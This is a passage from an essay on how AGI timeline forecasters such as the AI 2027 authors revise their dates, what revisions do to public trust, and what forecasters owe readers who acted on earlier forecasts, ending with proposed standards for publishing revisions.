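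*What are the Odds?* (Vrablicz, 2021), a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, did not find this effect. Vrablicz gave 106 people stories in which a probability either rose from 90% to 95% or fell from 100% to 95%. Both groups rated the events about equally distant, at 3.18 and 3.19 on a seven-point scale. Vrablicz suggests that people may not expect much further movement once a figure is near 100%. In Maglio and Polman's comparable experiments, the final probabilities were all below 50%. Her questions also differed from theirs. For example, she told people the chance of sunshine and then asked how close a camping trip felt.

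These studies measured how close an event felt, how worried people were and what they chose, not whether they trusted the forecaster. They suggest that people can overreact to a revision while still trusting the forecaster who made it. Suppose two forecasters both give AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, one up from 30% and the other down from 70%. The first may sound more alarming, although someone who trusts both equally should prepare the same way in either case. None of these experiments changed the predicted date of an event, so it is unclear whether moving a forecast from 2028 to 2030 feels like lowering a probability.

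Vrablicz reports that the effect Maglio and Polman found also disappeared when people believed there would be no further revisions. An AGI forecaster can't honestly promise that a forecast is final.

### Hiding uncertainty, then reversing

How much a revision damages trust may depend on how confident the original forecast sounded. Sarah Kreps and Doug Kriner ran five survey experiments with more than 6,000 Americans in May and June 2020, while Covid-19 projections were changing quickly. In *Model uncertainty, political contestation, and public trust in science*, they found that emphasising uncertainty could lower trust in science in some contexts, while playing it down could raise support for science-based policy. But they also found that if the projections later reversed, this support might fall back and trust in science might even decline.

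Lifland was reluctant in June 2025 to add a prominent warning about guesswork, and the experiments suggest that such warnings do sometimes reduce trust. But reversing a forecast later is riskier if forecasters didn't make their uncertainty clear, and the AI 2027 authors have since moved their dates in both directions.

The Covid-19 experiments also took place during a political fight. Criticism of the science by Democratic politicians did more damage than criticism by Republicans. If AI forecasts work similarly, who criticizes a forecast could matter as much as how far it was revised. Yudkowsky's complaint about AI 2027's title might have hurt its authors more than the posts by White House officials did, because he shares the authors' fear of AI. This is only a guess, based on experiments about a different subject.

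A forecaster who honestly becomes less certain may lose trust too. In *Trusting an uncertain forecaster*, Løhre, Teigen and Hohle (2015) had people judge a fictional climate scientist who gave one range of outcomes in 2001 and another in 2014. In their first experiment, people trusted the scientist more when the range had narrowed than when it had widened, even though the 2014 range was the same in both cases.

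The second experiment did not repeat that general result. It suggested that lowering the bottom of the range reduced trust while raising the top did not, perhaps because people read a higher top as a warning of greater danger. The difference between the two fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.061).

For AGI dates the direction is reversed, because the earliest date is usually the most alarming. If people are more forgiving when a range widens towards danger, they might accept a forecaster adding earlier dates more readily than later ones. Lifland's 43-year range for the AC may accurately describe what he knows, but readers could mistake its width for a lack of skill.

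### Admitting that a finding was wrong

Scientists often fear that conceding an error will make them look incompetent. Fetterman and Sassenberg tested this fear with 281 published scientists in *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists* (2015). In some of the hypothetical scenarios, according to Retraction Watch's *Having non-replicable data may not hurt your rep, says study* (2015), scientists thought of a finding of their own that they were particularly proud of and imagined what would happen to their reputation if another team failed to reproduce it.

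The scientists overestimated the damage. Science News' *In science, a lack of replication shouldn't kill your reputation* reports that they also rated a researcher who admitted being wrong higher than one who defended the original result. Not all the effects were large; the smallest had a Cohen's f of 0.143, equivalent to a d of about 0.29 when comparing two groups.

Ebersole, Axt and Nosek (2016) surveyed 4,786 American adults, 428 undergraduates and 313 researchers. People judged scientists more by how they pursued knowledge and responded to attempts to replicate their work than by whether their original results were true.

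This seems to conflict with the snow experiments, in which being wrong mattered most. But the students in those experiments needed an accurate number to make a decision, whereas the people in Ebersole and colleagues' surveys were judging a scientist's character and ability. AGI forecasters are judged in both ways. A reader can admire Lifland for taking responsibility for the bug in the timelines model and still be less willing to plan around his next forecast.

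In two experiments, 1,065 Americans read made-up news reports about a professor after another scientist had failed to reproduce the professor's finding. Depending on the version, the professor admitted being wrong, stood by the finding or declined to comment. People rated the professor as most trustworthy, and as having the most expertise, when the professor admitted being wrong. The admission did not reliably raise or lower their trust in science, psychology or medicine in general. By analogy, AI forecasters who admit a mistake might protect their own reputations without making people trust AI forecasting more.

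These experiments compare admitting an error with denying it or saying nothing after somebody else has exposed it. That closely matches the case of the bug, which titotal found and Lifland then acknowledged. The experiments are less relevant to the graph error that the AI 2027 authors found and reported themselves, since staying silent might have kept it hidden. Altenmüller and colleagues studied a closer case in 2021 and found that the public considers researchers who correct their own errors more trustworthy and credible.

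A missed date is also less clear-cut than a failed replication. If 2027 ends without AGI, and Kokotajlo did put the chance at about 40% when AI 2027 came out, he can truthfully say that he had considered this outcome more likely than not. He would be explaining his forecast rather than admitting an error, and an audience that remembers only the title may hear an excuse. The experiments gave people a simple choice between a scientist who said "I was wrong" and one who didn't, so they can't show how people would react to a forecaster who was right about the probability but whose most likely year passed without AGI.

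Anthropic never gave a probability for its early-2027 deadline, so if the deadline passes without powerful AI, its position will be closer to the one in the experiments. If people react to companies as they do to individual scientists, the evidence suggests that plainly admitting the error would earn more trust than arguing that current models already meet the definition.

### Repeated false alarms

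When forecasters warn of a disaster that doesn't come, people may ignore the next warning. Burgeno and Joslyn cite a study in which patients who imagined a mammogram had wrongly suggested breast cancer said they would trust the test less and be more likely to delay their next one. In another study they cite, people used temperature forecasts to decide when to salt roads, and a run of poor forecasts kept their trust low long after the forecasts improved.

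Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) describes a laboratory experiment in which LeClerc and Joslyn varied how often people experienced false alarms and how far off the warnings were, then looked at the effect on trust. As the headline indicates, false alarms made people less willing to follow later warnings.

The effect is harder to isolate outside the laboratory. Insurance Journal notes that people who refuse to evacuate also worry about travel costs, dangerous roads and looting, so ignoring a warning doesn't prove distrust. Likewise, someone who reads an AGI forecast and does nothing may believe it but not know what to do.

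Even a perfect warning system will produce false alarms when missing a disaster is worse than preparing for one. In the snow experiments, the penalty was 2 points for closing a school and 6 for failing to close it in heavy snow, so closing was worthwhile whenever the chance of heavy snow was above one in three. An adviser facing a long series of days with a 40% chance should close the school every time, even though 60% of the closures would be unnecessary.

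An audience needs to see many outcomes to tell that such an adviser is doing a good job. Each student in the snow experiments saw 24 outcomes, roughly enough for a basic check of calibration. Forecasts of when AGI will arrive can be checked against only one outcome, and people who accuse forecasters of crying wolf may do so before that outcome is known.

AI forecasters can give people more results to judge them by if they also publish shorter-term predictions. Within a year or so, readers could compare events with Cotra's ten milestones for 2026 and with the AI 2027 predictions that Lifland and Kokotajlo graded. A good record on these would be a reason to trust the forecasters' judgement about the pace of AI progress, but weaker evidence that they have the date of AGI right. Forecasters can correctly predict test scores and revenue and still misjudge how much more AI must improve before it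 can replace a company's researchers.

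## What does a forecaster owe people who acted on an earlier date?

A student who reads that AGI may arrive before graduation might leave university, and someone who doubts they will have a normal old age might stop saving for retirement. If the forecaster then moves the date, these people have more to lose than volunteers in an experiment on trust. The forecaster can tell them that the date has changed, but can't give back their time or money. How strong the duty to tell them is depends partly on what they did and whose forecast they relied on.

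### Who acted, and on whose forecast

People were changing their lives because of AI well before AI 2027 came out. A reporter for Marketplace's *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution* (2023) interviewed several of them:

- Joshua Clymer had taken a gap year from Columbia University, was spending part of it at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and didn't think he would go back. He thought AI would very probably replace most jobs within two decades.
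- Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, wasn't paying into his 401(k), an American retirement account that is costly to empty early. He wanted money he could reach in a disaster.
- Sharon Korinek and her husband Anton, an economist who studies AI, weren't saving for their children's college education and were planning an unusually expensive holiday.

None of them attributed these choices to a particular forecaster's date, and Hendrycks and Anton Korinek knew enough to form their own views. The same is true of Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and told a journalist in 2025 that he had stopped saving for retirement.

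Small revisions hardly matter to decisions like these. Hendrycks was in his late twenties and would normally retire around 2060, so it makes little difference to him whether AGI arrives in 2028 or 2030. The Korineks' children were 8 and 6, and will reach college age around 2033 and 2035. A student due to graduate in 2027 has much more reason to care about a two-year change.

One such student asked for advice on the forum LessWrong in *Should i drop uni, because of AI?*. The student was 19, in the first year of a maths degree in the EU, and had recently read AI 2027. They expected to graduate in mid or late 2027 and bet that AGI would by then do their "brain work" better and more cheaply. They were thinking of learning a trade and enjoying the next two or three years. But they had worried about AI before reading the scenario, and they also mentioned Yudkowsky and prediction markets. There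 is no public record of what they decided.

Another student, in the American class of 2028, described a similar choice in *How do I plan my life in a world with rapid AI development*, citing a 48% chance of AGI before 2028 on the prediction market Manifold and a median of 2030 on the forecasting site Metaculus. The post was online by March 2025, so AI 2027 can't have prompted it.

AI 2027 persuaded some readers. A student writing in Tatler, the newspaper of Lakeside School, spent a summer on the scenario and concluded that its central argument was "uncomfortably plausible". The blogger behind *Musings on the AI Apocalypse* (2025) thought the idea of nanobots within two years was absurd but used the scenario as a baseline for judging later events. Vice President Vance also read it, but this had no clear effect on policy.

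The best-documented decisions therefore came from general expectations about AI, while the clearest link to AI 2027 is a student who hadn't yet decided. This evidence is too limited to say how many people changed their lives because of the scenario, but it does show that its forecasters should have expected some readers to consider doing so.

### The argument for a duty to inform

The case for telling people about a revision has three premises and a conclusion:

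1. The forecaster invited people to believe something.
2. The forecaster could foresee that some of them would make costly decisions because of it.
3. Telling them about a change costs little and can prevent some of their losses.
4. So the forecaster should try to get the revision to the people who received the original claim.

In *Getting Told and Being Believed*, the philosopher Richard Moran argues that when you tell someone something, you take responsibility for its truth, and that this gives the listener a different kind of reason to believe it than ordinary evidence would. Edward Hinchman similarly argues in *Telling as Inviting to Trust* that a speaker can be responsible for getting a listener into trouble.

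If a friend tells you that a shop closes early and she had no good reason to think so, you have a right to complain. A stranger who overhears her has just as much reason to believe her but no right to complain, according to a review of Moran's book *The Exchange of Words*. AI 2027's readers were unlike the stranger, because it was published for the public and encouraged them to debate it.

The conclusion also needs a principle about preventing losses, such as the one Thomas Scanlon proposed in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Under it, if you have deliberately or carelessly led someone to expect you to do something, and you have good reason to think they will lose a lot if you don't, you must take reasonable steps to prevent the loss. *Criticism of Hume on Promises* (2023), a set of course notes from Pomona College, explains that you can satisfy this principle by warning the person or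 compensating them. Only Scanlon's separate principle about promises requires you to do what they expect. A forecaster can't make AGI arrive on schedule, so a warning is the obvious remedy.

Scanlon's principles are about what a speaker will do. *Scanlon's Principle M* (Lee, 2010) reproduces a related principle, which forbids getting someone to do you a favour by leading them to expect one in return that you don't intend to do. A forecast of AGI is about what will happen in the world, not what the forecaster will do, so the principle of loss prevention covers it only by analogy.

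The analogy works best for information that only the forecaster has. When you change your plans, you know before the person relying on you does. Similarly, Kokotajlo's readers could follow AI news as well as he could, but they couldn't know that his median had moved from 2028 to the end of 2029 until he told them.

In April 2026 the AI Futures Project said it was tentatively planning to revise its forecasts every quarter, and in August Lifland and colleagues said they intended to keep updating regularly. Readers may now reasonably take a long silence to mean that the dates haven't changed, so the forecasters should say so if they stop updating.

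### Wrong when said, or overtaken later

American securities law distinguishes between a *duty to correct* and a *duty to update*. A company has a duty to correct a statement about the past or present if it discovers that the statement was untrue when made. A duty to update would require the company to revise a forecast that was reasonable when issued but has since become unreliable.

In *Stransky v. Cummins Engine* (1995), the US Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit held that a company can be liable for a projection it made in bad faith or without a reasonable basis, but doesn't have to revise a projection just because events turn out differently. Warranties on Cummins's redesigned diesel engines had cost more than expected, and a shareholder claimed that the company's earlier optimistic statements had misled investors.

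American courts disagree about whether companies have a duty to update their forecasts. In 1997 the Third Circuit let shareholders sue Quaker Oats, which had published a target for its debt while planning an acquisition that would put the target out of reach. Courts that recognise a duty to update usually keep it narrow. Congress gave companies extra legal protection for forward-looking statements in 1995, but specified that this protection created no duty to update them.

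This distinction separates AI 2027's programming bug from most of the later changes of date. The bug made the model's published output wrong from the start, which calls for a correction even if nobody's personal forecast changes. By contrast, Kokotajlo moved his median in August 2025 after discussing timelines with Greenblatt, and Lifland and colleagues moved theirs in November 2026 mainly because of METR's report. Under *Stransky*, a company in their position would have had no duty to announce either change.

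The law offers less guidance on whether forecasters have a *moral* duty to announce such changes. Courts have to consider that a legal duty to update could expose a company to huge damages whenever it publishes a projection. A moral duty that only requires adding a sentence to a website doesn't carry that risk, so it can apply more widely than a legal one.

The distinction still affects how urgent a notice is and what it should include. The buggy output was a number the authors never meant to give, while Kokotajlo's original median was his honest view, which he later changed. People who relied on either should hear about the change, but only those who relied on the buggy output should also hear that the original number was a mistake.

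### Four objections

Forecasters can reply that they never invited anyone to rely on the date. In AI 2027, Kokotajlo and colleagues published their uncertainty and wrote that the scenario was "not a recommendation or exhortation". The reviewer of Moran's book supports this defence by arguing that people can hedge an assertion but not an assurance. For example, you can't guarantee that a shop will be open and add that you might be wrong.

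Someone who gives AGI a 40% chance by the end of 2027 assures readers only that 40% is their real estimate and that they have reasons for it, so readers can't complain merely because AGI doesn't arrive by then. But if the forecaster later thinks the chance is 15%, anyone still relying on the old number is wrong about what the forecaster thinks. Readers should therefore stake less on a hedged forecast, but the forecaster still has reason to tell them when it changes.

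A forecast that comes with advice more strongly invites people to act on it. In January, Fortune (2026) reported Elon Musk's claim that AI would make retirement savings irrelevant. Fewer than half of the Americans in a survey it cited said they could pay a $2,000 expense from savings. Musk's prediction applies directly to listeners' own money. If he came to doubt it, he would have more reason than the AI 2027 team to seek out the people who had believed him.

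A forecaster might also say that the audience is too large to reach. Lawyers have a similar worry about liability for negligence that causes only financial loss. The legal scholar Stephen Perry proposed that people owe a duty of care when they appear to invite others to rely on them for information. Jane Stapleton identified reasons to refuse liability even so, including that it would expose someone to an unlimited number of claims and that the victims had other ways to protect themselves.

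The size of the audience is a good argument against compensating readers but a weak one against posting a notice. About a million people visited AI 2027's website in its first few weeks. Suppose one in 10,000 made a serious decision because of it. That would be 100 people whom the forecasters couldn't identify. If a notice on the same page reached only ten of them and saved each $5,000, it would prevent $50,000 in losses for perhaps an hour's work. Apart from the visitor count, these numbers are invented, but the notice would be worth writing even if it prevented only $500 in losses.

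The duty should therefore cover the channels a forecaster controls and reasonable efforts to correct anyone who misreports the forecast. The AI Futures Project tried to correct newspapers in January 2026, but it can't be responsible for everyone who repeats an old date. In October 2026, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) still reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median "from 2027 to 2034". His median had already moved from 2027 to 2028 before the scenario came out, and in January 2026 it was December 2030. He had moved his forecast earlier twice since then. People misled by that article have a complaint against the site that published it.

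The authors are responsible for the scenario's own website. They published forecasts with earlier dates in April and August 2026, and updating the "latest forecasts" link on the front page would have taken minutes, but in September it still led to an address dated 26 January 2026.

Others object that adults are free to make their own choices. One person who answered the maths student had left a master's degree because of AI but advised against dropping out. They pointed out that AI 2027 was one forecast among many, that progress could be much faster or slower, and that universities often let students take a break or change subject. Anyone making a decision this large should look at more than one forecast and check whether they are still current.

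That is a reason not to hold the forecaster responsible for the whole loss, but it doesn't excuse keeping quiet about a revision, because people choose better when they have current information. The student needs to know what the forecaster now believes, and can weigh that alongside savings, interests and other evidence that the forecaster knows nothing about. The forecaster doesn't need to tell the student whether to stay at university.

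The most serious objection to heavy duties is that they would silence honest forecasters. Someone who publishes a date and a probability gives people something definite to rely on, unlike someone who says only that AGI is "coming soon". If forecasters owed money to everyone who acted on a date they later changed, careful people would stop publishing dates, and the remaining forecasters would be vaguer or more reckless.

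Keeping the duty small largely avoids this problem. Forecasters who publish quarterly updates already do most of what it requires, and they needn't announce every change of a few weeks. The duty should also cover vague but influential statements. Anthropic, for example, gave the White House an early-2027 prediction without a probability. If the company stops believing that prediction, it should tell the officials it advised, just as it would have to if it had said 50%.

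### A student who left in mid-2025

Consider a student like the one on LessWrong who did leave university in mid-2025, two years before graduating, because of the scenario. Let *p* be the chance that AGI arrives by the end of 2027, roughly when the student would have finished. Let *G* be the value of the degree if AGI hasn't arrived by then, and *C* the value of the time the student would have wasted on it if AGI has. Staying is better when

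(1 − p) × G > p × C, or G/C > p/(1 − p)

In the earlier lognormal example, which resembles Kokotajlo's beliefs at launch, *p* was 36%. Moving the median to December 2030, where his was by January 2026, lowers *p* to about 8% if the relative spread stays the same, or 15% if it is somewhat wider (σ = 0.9). The November figures are the authors' own range for TED-AI.

| Forecast | Chance of AGI by the end of 2027 | Staying is better if G/C is above |
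|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 36% | 0.56 |
| January 2026 | 8–15% | 0.09–0.18 |
| November 2026 | 35–65% | 0.54–1.86 |

On these numbers, a student who valued the degree as much as the time it took (G/C = 1) had no reason to leave in 2025. Leaving would have made sense only if AGI was more likely than not by the end of 2027, and AI 2027 did not claim that at launch. A student who left because the title made 2027 sound like the expected date needed a clarification before deciding, rather than a later revision. AI 2027 did not have one at the top of its page until 22 November 2025, too late for anyone who had left that summer.

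For a student who valued the time more highly, with G/C at 0.4, leaving was reasonable in April 2025, but the later forecasts favoured going back, so prompt news would have been useful. Kokotajlo moved his median to the end of 2029 in August 2025, about a month before many universities start their autumn term. A note on the scenario's page that month might have helped the student return in time. The authors had no duty to compensate the student for the lost year, because they had honestly reported a substantial chance of AGI by 2027 and the student had decided that it was high enough to justify leaving.

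If the student went back in January 2026, returning wasn't a mistake at the time, because the authors then thought AGI by the end of 2027 was unlikely. The November forecast may make it look like another mistake. The student now needs to hear about the new range as promptly as the old one, and to redo the calculation with much less of the degree left to finish.

### Someone who relaxed in January 2026

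Suppose someone had been preparing for AGI by keeping extra cash and looking for work that AI would take longer to automate. They stopped in January 2026, when newspapers reported that the danger had moved to 2034, and were shocked in November.

Even the actual January forecast gave this person little reason to stop preparing. Suppose that preparing until the end of 2027 would cost $1,000 and would save them $20,000 if AGI arrived by then. Preparing is worthwhile if the chance of AGI by then is above $1,000 / $20,000, or 5%. The January estimates in the table are all higher than that. Like the student, this person treated one year as the whole forecast.

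The forecasters published a warning within three months. Their April update, subtitled "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!", brought the dates forward, and their August update brought them forward slightly again. Subscribers to their blog would have seen both updates, but people who had read only the newspapers probably saw neither, and anyone who went back to the scenario's website could have followed the outdated link.

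The authors met most of their duty to this person but missed an easy opportunity on their front page. They couldn't have given notice of November's large change much earlier, because it surprised them too. Once they had METR's report, Lifland and colleagues published quickly and asked readers to correct any mistakes, which was sensible because some readers might have been relying on a date several years too late.

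### Should people who expected 2027 reconsider in 2028?

In mid-2025 a LessWrong contributor proposed January 2028 as a date for people worried about AI to check whether they had been wrong. The contributor said that if the situation then felt basically the same as in 2025, they should pause and seriously reconsider their focus on catastrophe. The contributor compared this to a stop-loss order, an advance instruction to sell a share if its price falls too far.

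The proposer worried that AGI would always seem imminent. Campaigners had been trying to frighten people into action for about two decades, and after each missed date they could set a slightly later one without anyone questioning the strategy. If AI 2027 didn't come true, its supporters could even claim that their warning had prevented it. Agreeing on a test beforehand would make such excuses harder.

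Many readers objected to the choice of 2028. One said that most people they knew with fairly short timelines considered 2032 to 2037 most likely, so those people would expect 2028 to be uneventful. The proposer hadn't known this, despite belonging to the community since 2011, and said that almost everyone they heard from was worried about the next few years.

That exchange shows how easily an early forecast can draw attention away from later ones. Another participant pointed out that AI 2027 had an animated website and a YouTube video, and so reached far more ordinary people than forecasts with later dates did. The reader who had objected to 2028 thought it reasonable to concentrate on near dates, because they require action sooner, but expected many people to conclude wrongly that experts had confidently predicted those dates. That reader wanted similar scenarios with later dates.

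One of AI 2027's authors confirmed that they had honestly believed in a timeline that short. Over the previous year, their median had moved back by about a year, to the end of 2028. People who had heard only "2027" were learning of the change from a comment under someone else's post.

Other commenters questioned waiting for a single date, arguing that anyone with good reason to doubt a forecast should lower their confidence now and keep adjusting it as evidence comes in. One argued that working frantically until 2028 and then relaxing was backwards, and that most people should take things easier now and work harder if AGI gets close. Another suggested 2032 or 2034 as a better checkpoint, because companies probably can't keep increasing spending on computing power at the current rate much beyond 2030. If AI hasn't transformed the world by then, progress is likely to slow.

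How much January 2028 can show depends on what someone predicted. Suppose you start out trusting a forecaster and a sceptic equally, and the sceptic gives the event a 2% chance by the end of 2027. If it doesn't happen, your trust in the forecaster should change as follows:

| Forecaster's chance of the event by the end of 2027 | Trust in the forecaster if it does not happen |
|---|---|
| 6% (someone who expects AGI around 2034) | 49% |
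| 36% (the launch example for AI 2027) | 40% |
| 60% (one reading of "probably" in the November forecast of a SAR) | 29% |

The critics were therefore right that 2028 would be a poor test for most people worried about AI, and only a modest one for AI 2027 as originally meant. It became a better test of AI 2027's authors in November 2026, when they all said that a SAR would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. If companies keep going at full speed and no SAR has arrived by January 2028, the authors should say what they now believe, without waiting for people who planned around that forecast to ask.

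The proposer's own condition will be harder to apply. AI has already changed a great deal since mid-2025, so January 2028 is unlikely to feel the same even if AGI is still years away. One person could then say the alarm was justified, and another that AGI was still imminent. They would have less room to disagree about a named milestone, such as a SAR, with a date and probability attached.

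## What should a public revision contain?

A forecaster who should tell readers about a revision still has to decide what to say, where and how often. Climate scientists, scientific journals and hurricane forecasters have dealt with this problem for longer and have written rules for it, most of which can be adapted to AGI forecasts.

### A correction that left out the error

In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published a wrong date for the disappearance of Himalayan glaciers. The passage, quoted in Raloff's *IPCC admits Himalayan glacier error*, put a "very high" likelihood on the glaciers disappearing "by the year 2035 and perhaps sooner" if they kept shrinking at the same rate.

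The IPCC (2010) responded with a short statement on 20 January. Its leaders began by quoting a broader conclusion about melting glaciers from another volume and calling it "robust". They admitted that one paragraph in a 938-page volume relied on "poorly substantiated estimates" of how fast the glaciers were receding and when they would disappear. They expressed regret for not following IPCC procedures and gave the paragraph's location in a footnote. They never mentioned 2035 or offered a better date.

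Journalists had to identify the wrong claim. MIT Technology Review's *Climate Change Authority Admits Mistake* (2010) noted that the panel hadn't quoted the error, and reported that Christopher Field, who by then led the relevant working group, had confirmed it was the 2035 claim. An engineer who had planned a reservoir around 2035 could have read the panel's whole statement without learning that the date was wrong.

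The panel then wrote a procedure for handling future errors. Its chair submitted a draft, IPCC (2010), that October, and the final version, IPCC (2011), followed in May, 16 months after the glacier statement. The procedure covers only errors that authors could have avoided with the information they had at the time. It excludes new research and differences of opinion, as does the panel's current summary of the rules, IPCC (2024). By this test, the AI 2027 team's programming bug was an error, but their change of dates after METR's report mostly wasn't.

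If a chapter's authors deny that they made a mistake, the procedure calls for a small group to review the claim. If the dispute continues, the chair appoints at least three experts who had no part in writing the chapter. If their review doesn't settle it, the panel posts a "Contested Erratum" describing the alleged error and the continuing disagreement. Appointing each group can take two months and its review another two, so a disputed case can take eight months before anyone drafts a correction.

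Before the IPCC posts a correction, it must check whether the error also affects the summaries that policymakers read. It then publishes the correction on its public *Errata* page, which lists corrections by report.

### Rules from journals and hurricane forecasters

The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises scientific journals on correcting and withdrawing papers, tells them to publish retraction notices promptly, make them free to read and link them to every online version of the paper. Each notice should also say who is retracting the paper and why. But COPE's chair, Nancy Chescheir, complained in Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more* that some notices reveal little except that the paper was retracted.

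According to the decision chart in Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines*, a journal should correct a paper if a small error leaves its conclusions intact, and retract it if there is clear evidence that its findings are unreliable. When a credible problem will take several months to investigate, COPE also recommends an "expression of concern" to warn readers immediately. The journal can later clear, correct or retract the paper.

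The US National Hurricane Center issues a full forecast every six hours while a storm is active, even if little has changed, and adds special advisories when something important happens in between. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi and Martinez, 2025) counts 347 official forecasts for the 2024 Atlantic season. Because people know when the next forecast is due, they have no reason to treat it as an admission of failure.

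The National Hurricane Center also checks its forecasts against what the storms did. Its *Forecast Verification* page has annual reports going back to 1968, and its database lists the errors of individual Atlantic forecasts since 1970. In *2025 NHC Verification Report Preview*, Cangialosi, Martinez and Papin (2025) explain that they look for bias as well as accuracy.

The full review, *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026), covers a season with three Category 5 hurricanes, the second-highest total on record. The centre published its bad result alongside its good one. According to *New Publication*, a summary from CIRA, a research institute at Colorado State University, the centre's forecasts of where Atlantic storms would go beat the previous five-year average at every range, but its forecasts of their strength suffered because some storms intensified rapidly.

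Rules about notices don't settle how much uncertainty a revision should include. Keohane, Lane and Oppenheimer (2014), in *The ethics of scientific communication under uncertainty*, propose five principles: honesty, precision, relevance to the audience, transparency about the process, and clarity about how uncertain the conclusions are. They discuss the IPCC's 2007 projections of sea-level rise, which were incomplete because scientists were too unsure how much disintegrating ice sheets in Greenland and West Antarctica would add. Some readers may therefore have underestimated the danger.

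Keohane and his colleagues accept that scientists must sometimes trade one principle against another. In *The ethics of expert communication*, Desmond doubts that transparency rules can settle these trade-offs. An expert who explains every assumption may give people nothing they can use, while one who only names the safe option may burden some of them needlessly. A forecaster can ease the problem by publishing a short notice with a link to the full analysis.

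### Eight standards for AGI forecasters

These precedents suggest eight standards. The last column gives a verdict on the AI Futures Project, based on its revisions since AI 2027 came out.

| Standard | Precedent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the same milestone and statistic before and after | The glacier statement, which gave neither the old date nor a new one | Partial |
| Give the reason, and say whether it was an error or new evidence | Retraction notices and the IPCC's error procedure | Pass in 2026, partial in 2025 |
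| Put a dated notice on the original page | Retraction notices | Partial |
| Try to reach as many people as the original did | Free notices linked to every version of a paper | Mostly fail |
| Keep old forecasts accessible | The hurricane archive | Pass |
| Fix a schedule, and say in advance what would change the forecast | Six-hourly hurricane forecasts | Partial |
| Score past predictions | Annual hurricane reviews | Pass |
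| Treat moves to earlier and later dates alike | Checks for bias in hurricane forecasts | Partial |

A revision should use the same statistic as the forecast it replaces. The AI Futures Project made its best comparison in January 2026, when it separated modes from medians and personal forecasts from model outputs. The November summary is harder to follow because Lifland and colleagues gave Kokotajlo's old forecast as a 50% chance of a SAR before 2029, but the new one only as "likely" in 2027. A careful reader can work out that his median had moved from the end of 2028 to some time in 2027, but Lifland and colleagues could have stated this directly. For TED-AI, the summary gave only a range covering the whole group, which readers can't compare with any one author's earlier forecast.

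A public revision should give its **reasons** and separate new evidence from corrections. In April 2026 the team listed its new data separately from Kokotajlo's change of mind about what an AC requires. In November it named METR's report as the main reason and admitted that its model had been wrong. The AI Futures Project called its August decision to assume no deliberate slowdown a clarification, and edited its supporting documents to match. The July 2025 revision was weaker because Lifland gave a single two-year shift that combined corrections with new evidence.

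**A public revision should include a notice on the original page.** In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a dated paragraph to AI 2027 and explained why they had added it. But the paragraph gave only a link instead of a new forecast, and the link was out of date by the following September. Lifland and Kokotajlo handled this better in their February 2026 grading post. When they raised their estimate of the pace of progress in July, they put the new figure, 75%, directly below the old one, 65%, with the month of the change.

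**Reach.** The team deserves some credit for writing to newspapers in January 2026 to correct their reports. In April and August, it announced the earlier dates mainly to people who already followed its blog. The August post got 118 likes, while the scenario's website had about a million early visitors. Likes are a poor measure of readership, but the blog almost certainly reached far fewer people than the website. Announcing the new dates on the scenario's front page would have been the easiest way to reach the original readers.

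**Old forecasts.** The team's history of its AGI medians goes back to 2018, quotes the statements it relies on and marks years with no record as "unknown". The interactive model also keeps forecasts made on different dates on separate pages, so a new forecast doesn't erase the previous one.

A public revision should include **a schedule** for future updates. The AI Futures Project's quarterly schedule was tentative, and its second-quarter update came out on 16 August, 47 days after the quarter ended. Lifland and colleagues said they had been busy with other publications and needed time to change the model. The next update took 86 days.

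The team has done less to say in advance what would change its mind. Kokotajlo came closest in August, when he explained that progress at 75% of the scenario's pace would bring an AC in mid-2027, and progress at 60% would bring it in early 2028. He could have done the same with the coding-uplift formula. With his other inputs unchanged, the doubling time of (uplift − 1) gives these dates:

| Doubling time | Date of AC |
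|---|---|
| 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| 5 months (his estimate) | May 2028 |
| 8 months | June 2029 |

The 3.5-month figure is the team's own adjusted estimate from surveys of Anthropic's staff. If Kokotajlo had published a table like this, readers could have checked whether he moved his date as far as he said he would.

**Scores.** The team graded its predictions in February 2026 and again in August, and published the details both times. It also compared some of its results with those of other forecasters, which helps show whether a prediction was unusually bad or simply difficult. Respondents to a 2025 survey expected AI to score 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of that year, and the score was 81%, so AI 2027 wasn't alone in predicting too high a score. The respondents underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two, while AI 2027 was nearly right about OpenAI's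 revenue.

One of the August judgements was premature. Lifland compared his launch median of 2030 for the superhuman coder with the model's output of December 2028, and wrote that his own figure now looked "more right". The milestone hadn't arrived, so he was checking an old forecast against a newer one. Twelve weeks later he expected a SAR, which is harder to build than a superhuman coder, in 2027. Hurricane forecasters avoid this problem by judging their forecasts only after they know what the storm did.

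**Both directions.** The AI Futures Project told readers in April 2026 that it would move its forecasts both earlier and later, and it has, but it announced the earlier dates more prominently. According to the project's history, Kokotajlo moved his median to the end of 2029 in an informal post recommending Ryan Greenblatt's analysis, and to 2030 in a reply that began "Yep!". Each move to an earlier date in 2026 got its own blog post. The team started its regular updates only in 2026, so the difference may reflect better habits rather than a preference for alarming news. How it announces its next move to a later date will be a fairer test.

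### A sample notice

The team could have placed something like this at the top of AI 2027's website in November:

> **We revised this forecast on 10 November 2026.** Daniel Kokotajlo's median date (50% likely by then) for AI that can replace a company's researchers has moved from the end of 2028 to some time in 2027. Our other forecasters also expect it in 2027. The main reason is new evidence from METR, which estimated how much AI is speeding up progress at Anthropic. Our model gave a speed-up this large less than a 4% chance, and we don't yet know why it was wrong. We assume no deliberate slowdown. We wrote this quickly and may correct it. We would move the date later if new measurements showed a much smaller speed-up. Our next update is due in February 2027, and earlier forecasts are in our archive.

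The date of the next update and the condition for moving later are invented. Everything else comes from the November post.

The notice omits the authors' call for a pause, which they can make in the full post. Desmond distinguishes expert claims about what is true from instructions about what people should do, and a reader might accept this forecast but oppose a pause. The notice also omits the 35–65% range for TED-AI, because that would need another definition and an earlier figure for comparison.

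### Do frequent updates amplify noise?

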